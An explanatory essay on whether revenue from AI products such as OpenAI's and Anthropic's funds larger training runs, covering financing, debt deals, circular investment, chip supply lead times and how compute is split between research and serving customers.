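# Does revenue from AI products fund larger training runs?

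## What is the loop between AI sales and larger training runs?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large AI models and sell access to them, by subscription or by usage. Developing a model requires a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips may work for months to fit a single model to data. The companies pay for some of this computing power, or compute, out of sales, and they raise much of the rest from investors and lenders who expect sales to grow. If larger training runs produce more capable models, and customers pay more for those models, then sales of each generation help pay for the next.

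Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's compute and finances, calls this process the "compute feedback loop", in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI" (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). You and Bye follow AI companies' revenue closely partly because of this loop, since revenue helps determine how much compute goes into later models as well as measuring how useful present ones are.

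In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, describes this loop as a "flywheel". Research uses compute to produce stronger models, those models lead to better products that more people adopt, and the resulting revenue pays for the next round of compute. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar says private capital and commercial partnerships support growth alongside product revenue, so even by the company's own account, sales do not cover the full cost.

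Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a September 2025 blog post that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue". This could be true even without any training, because a company with more customers than its chips can serve will sell more if it adds chips. The same effect could explain Friar's observation that OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Sales and larger training runs form a loop only if some of the compute goes into making better models, and those models bring in money that the old ones would not have.

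Both executives also needed to raise capital. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* links the post to the chipmaker Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Some critics called the investment circular because the money would return to Nvidia as chip orders.

### The four links

The proposed loop has four steps: revenue from AI products attracts financing, financing pays for compute, compute makes models more capable, and more capable models bring in revenue. Any one of these steps could fail even if the others held.

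AI sales can provide money for larger training runs in two ways. A company can spend whatever revenue remains, if any, after paying to serve its customers. It can also show its growing sales to investors and lenders, who may then put up far more than the sales themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes lenders who paid for Anthropic's equipment up front, relying on the company's promise to lease it and their own expectation that its revenue would rise. Sales make no difference to this outside funding if financiers would have supplied the same sum anyway, out of a general faith in AI or because they profit from selling chips.

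More spending adds compute only if suppliers can provide the chips, buildings and electricity. Otherwise it mostly raises the price of existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far had room to expand their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they probably had 15 to 20 percent of what was in operation at the end of 2025. They can take a larger share as their revenue and funding rise, but once they have most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

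More compute leads to more capable models only if two conditions hold. The company must use enough of its new chips to develop models rather than serve customers, and additional development must still produce noticeably better models.

Customers then have to pay for the improvement. You and Bye distinguish two reasons revenue might grow: progress (better models) and diffusion (the spread of AI to people and firms that weren't using it before). They expect diffusion would keep revenue rising for a while even if models stopped improving, so growing sales alone are weak evidence that customers are paying for better models. Competition can also keep a better model from bringing in more revenue. If a rival offers an equally good model, the price falls and customers keep most of the benefit. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models, GPT‑5.6 Luna, by 80 percent. A cut like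 that raises revenue from the model only if use grows more than fivefold.

These steps do not happen strictly in order. Friar notes that a company has to commit to compute years in advance, so it orders the chips for a future model long before it knows what the current one will earn. The order therefore depends in large part on expected revenue. High expectations can start the loop before there are many sales, and it could slow if confidence fell, even while sales were still rising.

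### Training, experiments and inference

An AI company uses its chips partly for inference, which means running finished models for customers or inside the company. The rest is R&D compute, which covers everything that goes into developing models. The final training runs of released models take up only a small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The remainder went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. They put the share of final runs at roughly 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. A company with more money for "training" will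 therefore spend most of it on experiments and other development work rather than on final training runs.

Companies differ in how they divide their compute between R&D and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at about half and half. Anthropic devoted a much larger share to development in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure behind future models.

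Serving customers and running research experiments compete for chips. Serving customers brings in money now, while an experiment may not pay off until next year, if at all. A sudden rise in demand can therefore take chips away from research in the short run, even as it brings in the money to order more. The same budget pays for both uses, but the chips are not fully interchangeable. Friar (2026) points out in *The Work Now Within Reach* that training a large model and running a fast interactive one make different demands on hardware, and OpenAI has designed its own chip for inference alone.

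Researchers expect more training compute to produce better models because of scaling laws, regularities they have found across models of very different sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its average error on text it has not seen, L, falls smoothly as training compute C increases, roughly as L = E + a·C⁻ᵇ, where E is the error that no amount of compute can remove and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11 percent of the removable error. Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took. This is why the industry needs income that grows so fast. Prediction error does not directly measure usefulness, but comparisons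 of finished models also link more compute to better performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among the leading models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier in its data. Behind the frontier, better methods matter more, and they substantially reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

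### Revenue, spending and promises

Reports about AI companies mix several kinds of dollar figure, and some apparent contradictions disappear once the reader can tell them apart.

Revenue is what a company earns from customers over a stated period. A revenue run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, so a company that earns $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year. The two figures differ widely for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, while its run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. You and Bye caution against comparing the two leading companies' revenue directly, because they count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only the part the platform passes on. For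 example, if a platform kept $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI would record $80.

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as chips, buildings and power supply, while operating expense is the day-to-day cost of running the business. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to run. Accountants spread the upfront cost over the years the equipment is in use.

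OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, largely from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The hyperscaler makes the capital expenditure, and the AI company pays recurring rent. Adding the rent to the capital expenditure counts the same machines twice. Comparing AI companies' revenue for one year with the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for that year is also misleading, because the equipment will work for several years and much of it serves other customers.

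A compute commitment is a contract to pay for compute in the future, often whether or not the buyer uses it. According to Kahn, Anthropic's commitments as of its October 2026 investor prospectus were at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By Epoch AI's figures, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

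One deal in Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's financing has all of these elements. A company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors and buys racks of Google's AI chips, which is capital expenditure. Anthropic has promised to lease the racks for five years, which is a commitment. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's lease payments then repay the loan. Most of the $34.5 billion loan had not been spent when the parties agreed to the deal, so a headline that gives the full amount does not show how much had been spent by then.

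Anthropic has committed to buying compute and owes much of the money whether or not it uses that compute, whereas many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company told prospective investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to have the cash for these commitments. Growth in sales therefore has to pay for compute already on order before it can pay for more.

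### The loop that needs no customers

Discussions of accelerating AI progress often conflate this loop with another, in which AI speeds up AI research directly. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers. If better systems make that research faster, and faster research makes better systems, each improvement speeds up the next even if nothing is sold. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could produce extremely rapid progress "even without the need for additional computer chips", through better algorithms alone. The obstacles they consider are the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the compute that experiments use, and they think developers might find ways around both. The revenue loop is limited instead by customers' budgets, lenders' patience and the time it takes to build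 a data centre.

The revenue loop and AI-driven research can each continue without the other. If all of a company's customers cancelled, the revenue loop would stop, but the company's AI systems could keep looking for better algorithms on whatever chips it could still afford. Sales could also pay for larger training runs even if AI turned out to be useless for research and human researchers were in charge of every step.

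Altman made the same distinction in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which treats AI's help with AI research as an early form of self-improvement and lists the economic flywheel of infrastructure separately. In practice, both loops run inside the same companies and support each other. Friar reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, and customers help to pay for the compute those agents run on. One of OpenAI's models also helped to cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent, which leaves more of each dollar of sales for other spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that AI improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Progress is therefore hard to attribute, since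 when a more capable model follows a year of high revenue, research agents may have contributed as much as the extra chips.

### Why safety researchers care

Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to keep them from causing harm. Some of that work also improves reliability, which is how consistently a model can repeat a task it does at least sometimes, correctly and without harmful side effects. Customers have good reason to pay for reliability. Friar argues that the true price of an AI model to a business is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors. If a firm has to check everything a model produces, the checking may cost more than the model.

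So a researcher who makes models more dependable may also raise sales, and those sales may lead to more capable models sooner. People who think such models could be dangerous see this as leaving less time to learn how to control them. People have made this argument before in the dispute over training on human feedback, a technique that makes models both better behaved and easier to sell.

The weight this worry deserves depends on the counterfactual effect of the research, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The company might have paid somebody else to fix the same fault a few months later, or investors might have financed the same data centres even if the product had been less dependable. Any extra revenue the research does bring in leads to a more capable model only if all four links hold.

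## How does revenue become money for computing power?

AI companies can buy compute with the cash left from sales after serving customers. Sales can also make investors willing to buy new shares and lenders willing to pay for hardware up front. Leftover cash is by far the smallest of these sources so far. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while investors put more than $200 billion into the company between February and November.

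### Cash left after serving customers

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* lists OpenAI's results line by line from audited documents, which the *Financial Times* verified. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering the product, which for OpenAI is probably mostly inference.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
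| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Left after serving customers | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI kept $5.57 billion of its 2025 revenue after serving customers, then spent $7.3 billion on marketing, sales and administration. By that count, revenue from customers paid for none of the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development. One could instead treat marketing as a separate investment in growth and count the whole $5.57 billion towards research, but that would still cover only 29 percent of research spending. The rest had to come from investors, either that year or in earlier funding rounds.

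Between the two years, OpenAI's revenue rose by $9.37 billion, and the company kept $4.52 billion of that increase after serving costs, or about 48 cents of each extra dollar. Its research and development spending rose by $11.37 billion. Even if all $4.52 billion had gone into research and development, outside money would have had to pay for 60 percent of the increase in that spending.

Part of OpenAI's operating loss involved no cash. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* finding that the loss was about $8 billion without non-cash items such as shares paid to staff and computing credits from Microsoft. The credits let OpenAI use Microsoft's machines without paying cash at the time, but they are outside support rather than revenue from customers.

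In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $2.2 billion of revenue left after paying to serve customers and spent $8.6 billion on research and development, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The $2.2 billion would cover about 26 percent of the research and development spending, slightly less than in 2025. In the second quarter, the operating loss grew to $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion.

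Anthropic came much closer to paying its own way. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, takes the figures for the first half of 2026 from the company's securities filing: $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs. All of Anthropic's other costs came to about $8 billion, so customers left roughly $8.3 billion towards the compute bill, and the shortfall was the company's operating loss of $693 million. (The $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for future models is larger than this whole compute bill, so it probably includes other development costs, such as researchers' pay.)

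Anthropic had a surplus in cash terms. Its operations generated $3.93 billion, partly because staff took some of their pay in shares and partly because of the timing of customer payments and supplier bills. The timing effect may not recur. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds that the company had only $482 million of capital expenditure, which left about $3.45 billion free. Capital expenditure was low because Anthropic rents most of its machines.

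The same filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion despite the cash surplus. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed to these lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money left the company. A similar item inflated OpenAI's net loss for 2025, so the operating result is a better guide to what either company can spend.

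Anthropic's surplus also depended on revenue growing faster than the supply of chips. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the company made its first operating profit. Its compute cost $5.6 billion that quarter, by Tully's figures, whereas at the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute. Chips are ordered in advance, so the supply cannot double in three months to meet new demand. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts and returned to an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations contributed to the loss. Still, it looks as if Anthropic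 spent spare revenue on chips about as soon as it could get them.

### Selling shares at a multiple of revenue

Investors often express the value of a fast-growing company as a multiple of its yearly revenue. Suppose an AI company has yearly revenue of $10 billion and investors value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion. If yearly revenue rises by $1 billion and the multiple stays the same, the company is worth $220 billion. It can now sell $20 billion of new shares and leave its earlier owners with a stake still worth $200 billion. (The $220 billion includes the new investors' money, as the valuations that AI companies announce usually do.) If the company kept 40 percent of its revenue after paying to serve customers, the extra $1 billion of sales would provide $400 million a year, so it would take 50 years to bring in the $20 billion that the share sale raises at once.

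Real companies sell a smaller fraction of themselves at a time. The money they raise per dollar of yearly revenue equals the valuation multiple times the fraction sold. At a multiple of 20, selling 7 percent of the company raises 20 × 0.07 = $1.40 per dollar of yearly revenue.

The largest share sales of 2026 ranged widely around that figure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion (TechSpot). In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more expected (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion. When it first sold shares to the public in November, it received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a group of technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic,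 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

| Funding in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue run rate | Multiple | Raised | Raised per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $852bn | $25bn | 34 | $122bn | $4.90 |
| Anthropic, May | $965bn | $47bn | 21 | $65bn | $1.40 |
| OpenAI, November | $1,250bn | $50bn | 25 | $11bn | $0.20 |
| Anthropic, November | $1,500bn | $68bn | 22 | $118bn | $1.70 |

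The run rate used for OpenAI's March round is from February, and the one used for Anthropic in November is its third-quarter revenue times four. The two companies' multiples are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's revenue would be higher, and its multiple lower, if it counted cloud sales the way Anthropic does.

An investor who pays 20 times revenue is paying mostly for growth. If a mature company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors value it at 20 times profit, it is worth five times its revenue. To justify a price of 20 times revenue on those terms, revenue has to quadruple, and it has to grow further to reward the investor for waiting. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation rests on one assumption, that the company's operations will cover its investment spending before its infrastructure payments peak. OpenAI has told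 investors that it hopes to be profitable by 2030.

Because the multiple depends on expected growth, a company can increase its sales and still lose value. If revenue rises from $10 billion to $15 billion while the multiple falls from 20 to 12, the company's value drops from $200 billion to $180 billion. Something milder seems to have happened to OpenAI. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* put its run rate at $50 billion, 77 percent higher than a year earlier but well below what investors had believed, and AI stocks fell. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the cut, and the new target was still far above the March figure. But its run rate had doubled since the winter, while its valuation had risen by less than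 half.

Money from share sales can also sit unused for some time. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion of it. Tully puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, perhaps because he leaves out some assets that Mowshowitz includes. On either count, Anthropic had used little of its investors' money, although $65 billion had arrived only in late May. At the end of September, its cash, short-term investments and available credit line came to $146.6 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That total excludes the November share sale. So the money Anthropic raised from share sales in 2026 paid for very little of the compute it used that year. It is meant to pay for chips that the company has ordered but not yet received.

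### Borrowing against promised payments

Borrowing lets an AI company use equipment that it hasn't paid for with revenue or shareholders' money. In November 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Lenders agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so it is a fair test of whether they will lend against future growth.

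The chips are more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. The special company that buys them and leases them to Anthropic has divided its debt into three slices, called tranches, each with its own interest rate and repayment priority. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when customers install more TPUs, has agreed to cover part of the losses on two of the tranches if Anthropic stops paying.

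| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | Last |

Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more on tranche B than on A2. Broadcom's backing of A2 explains only part of the difference, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders. Suppose Anthropic defaults while the full $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the chips sell for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders receive all of it, and Broadcom pays the other $10 billion they are owed. The B lenders get nothing. Without Broadcom, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose a third of their money, and the B lenders would still lose everything. A2 would therefore still be a much safer loan than B, and its lenders would accept a lower rate.

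The gap of 2.75 points therefore reflects two protections together. On $24 billion, it comes to $660 million a year, so Broadcom's backing saved at most that much in annual interest on A2. This limit covers only the interest on money that lenders did supply. It does not show whether they would have lent the other $30 billion at any reasonable rate without Broadcom. They lent only 13 percent of the total on the strength of Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the chips.

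Still, the loan was large for a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic repaid $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years, at about 6 percent interest, it would pay roughly $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly its entire revenue run rate when it announced the plan, so if revenue had stayed flat, the lease would have left almost nothing for staff or other suppliers. The lenders and Broadcom had bet on growth, and by the third quarter of 2026 the same payment would have taken about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue.

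The data centres depend on a longer chain of commitments. At each of five sites, a developer set up a company that borrowed money to construct the building. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space and sublets it to Anthropic. Google has promised the lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Fluidstack's initial lease there runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips.

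The $3.2 billion of debt at Lake Mariner pays 7.75 percent interest, even with Google's support. All of the debt has that support, so there is no unsupported portion to compare it with. Epoch AI suggests that lenders want compensation for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on what Google has promised. Delays matter because Fluidstack owes no rent until the space is ready, a risk that lenders against delivered chips don't face.

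Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's case supports this for companies whose suppliers will guarantee their payments. Broadcom wants to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028, together with Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that helped to arrange the chip loan. But Anthropic is only one company, and its revenue grew faster that year than almost anyone expected. Nobody has yet seen what happens to such loans when an AI company falls behind on its payments. Most of the lenders also have a claim on Broadcom or Google, whose income comes largely from other businesses. AI revenue persuades lenders both by making Anthropic's own promise to pay more credible and by making Broadcom and Google willing to add theirs.

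A company that can commit to multi-year contracts also pays less for compute. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute in Anthropic's third quarter cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts, according to its amended filing. A company whose revenue convinces a supplier to sign a five-year lease can therefore get more chips per dollar, but it still owes the rent if that revenue disappears. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

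### When the supplier is also the investor

Several of the companies that finance AI developers also sell to them. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) uses the term circular financing for investments in which the same money buys an equity stake and pays the supplier. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, and the AI company reports $10 billion of new investment. Both reports are accurate, even though none of the money came from AI users. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect acquired $10 billion of shares for $4 billion, so it may accept a share price that an ordinary investor would find too high.

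Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. Microsoft, which has been OpenAI's main cloud provider, has invested more than $13 billion in the company. By Zitron's figures, OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025 alone, more than Microsoft's total investment and more than OpenAI's revenue for the year. No one can tell whether a particular dollar of that bill came from a ChatGPT subscriber, another investor or Microsoft itself. IDC considers it nearly impossible for outsiders to separate the circular part of the industry's revenue from the rest, because none of the companies has a reason to publish the split.

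The problem is greater for suppliers' revenue than for the AI companies' own sales. An investment in OpenAI does not count as revenue, so it can inflate OpenAI's revenue only if the investor also buys OpenAI's products. According to Zitron's documents, SoftBank, a large shareholder, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue for the year. These two shareholders may have needed what they bought anyway, so they probably inflated OpenAI's revenue by less than that. A chip maker's or cloud provider's sales to AI companies are much weaker evidence of demand, because part of the money may have come from the seller's own investments in those companies.

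*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes further, claiming that the arrangement inflated the valuations. An investor that sells compute gains from every extra dollar a young company spends on it, whereas an ordinary investor presses the company to spend less. Grogan adds that an investor selling compute can set a high price for its own stake, and that the next round of investors then starts from that price. His main example is Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using internal models because the shares had no market price.

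Grogan is right that supplier-investors have weak reasons to demand thrift, but his claim about prices is weaker now. When he described the structure as already collapsing in March 2026, Anthropic's latest valuation was $380 billion, from a $30 billion funding round in February. Eight months later, the public offering gave the shares a market price. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26.0 billion of stock at $83 a share, the same price as everyone else. They supplied 22 percent of the money Anthropic received, and the other 78 percent came through an offering open to investors with no chips or cloud services to sell. Suppliers no longer set the price among themselves, although earlier private valuations may have influenced what buyers in that offering were willing to pay.

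When an AI company buys chips with money invested by the chip maker, that money pays for computing power without coming from the AI company's customers. This can fund larger training runs for as long as the chip maker expects its shares in the AI company to be worth something, and that expectation ultimately depends on AI revenue. The arrangement also ties the two companies' finances together. If the chip maker's sales fall, it has less to invest in AI companies just when those companies have less to spend on chips.

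## How much extra training does the money buy?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about seven cents of each compute dollar in 2024 on the final training runs of released models, about 26 cents on serving customers, and the rest on other development work. An extra dollar may also buy less compute than the last one, because chips, buildings and power take time to add.

### Lead times for chips, buildings and power

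Larger expansions take longer because they soon use up existing capacity. A start-up can rent idle chips within days, but a company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips often needs a new building for them, and a still larger expansion needs new power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale, roughly the delay between planning an expansion and using it.

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
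|---|---|---|
| Rent existing chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

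Individual projects vary widely around these figures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre called Colossus for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four or five years. A shortage of one component can also hold up everything else. An AI chip consists of a processor joined to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the memory and the joining process, called advanced packaging, as the bottlenecks in 2025, so making more processors alone would not have produced more finished chips that year.

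Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, and it expects this to slow the growth of compute. One reason is that nobody knows how much a thousandfold expansion would earn, so investors are likely to fund a tenfold one, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide about the next. Each round takes longer than the one before. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this estimate. At its growth rate then, it would have had $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

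Spending at the leading companies has sped up since then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

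Developers and their backers have made commitments before seeing results, contrary to what Epoch AI's argument assumes. Anthropic has already contracted for $125 billion to $150 billion of compute that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Early orders let construction begin before anyone knows how the current models will sell, but they do not make construction much faster. If money Anthropic raised in November 2026 helps pay for a new chip factory, that factory will probably not produce chips until 2030 or 2031.

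### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Lead times limit how fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow. A single company can add compute faster than that by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire first Colossus data centre to Anthropic, which increased Anthropic's compute by about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025 without anyone having to make new chips.

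Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its median estimates for the end of 2025, from the AI Chip Users explorer, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. The total is about 6.1 million.

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but some had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five used half. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither discloses how much of its compute goes to its AI laboratory. The world's other AI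 chips are used to select advertisements and social media posts, run smaller companies' language models, generate images and video, and do scientific work.

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and both kept quadrupling theirs each year while the total tripled, their share would grow by a third annually, reaching 27 percent after one year, 47 percent after three and 84 percent after five. In the sixth year they would need more chips than exist. According to a more recent entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, total compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the two companies would need more chips than exist in the fourth year.

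After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital expenditure every year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers alone will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings from $1 trillion would bring annual spending to $8 trillion, nearly 8 percent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, compute at the leading companies would grow more slowly. It would still grow even if spending stayed flat, because the industry would add new chips every year and each generation would do more for the same money.

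### When buyers have more money than there are chips

In 2026 the two leading companies' revenue grew faster than the supply of chips. Their combined revenue run rate rose 3.5-fold, from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Investors' money added to the demand for chips. Williams notes that at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic.

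When buyers' budgets grow faster than the number of chips, prices rise. The price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. But the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If a company triples its budget while the price rises by 30 percent, it gets about 2.3 times as much compute (3 ÷ 1.3). About 23 percent of the new budget covers the price increase and goes to the owners of the chips.

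A price rise affects some developers more than others. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, so a higher market price mainly affects what it pays for additional chips. Anthropic was more exposed because expensive short-term contracts made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

Higher prices also encourage suppliers to make more chips, but those chips take time to arrive. Until then, extra revenue in the industry mostly changes who uses the existing chips. A developer that outbids an advertising company or a smaller rival can train a larger model, and those chips may well have previously been used for something other than AI research. But when two leading developers bid for the same chips, one can enlarge its training run only by leaving fewer chips for the other.

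Even the highest bidder may not be able to buy enough compute. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "prioritize their own compute needs".

### Dividing compute between customers and research

Once the chips are running, the developer decides how many of them will serve customers. The split has varied widely between companies and years.

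| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $5.9bn | under $3.0bn | over 67% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

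The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their stock market filings. The others involve more guesswork. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brings total R&D compute to $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

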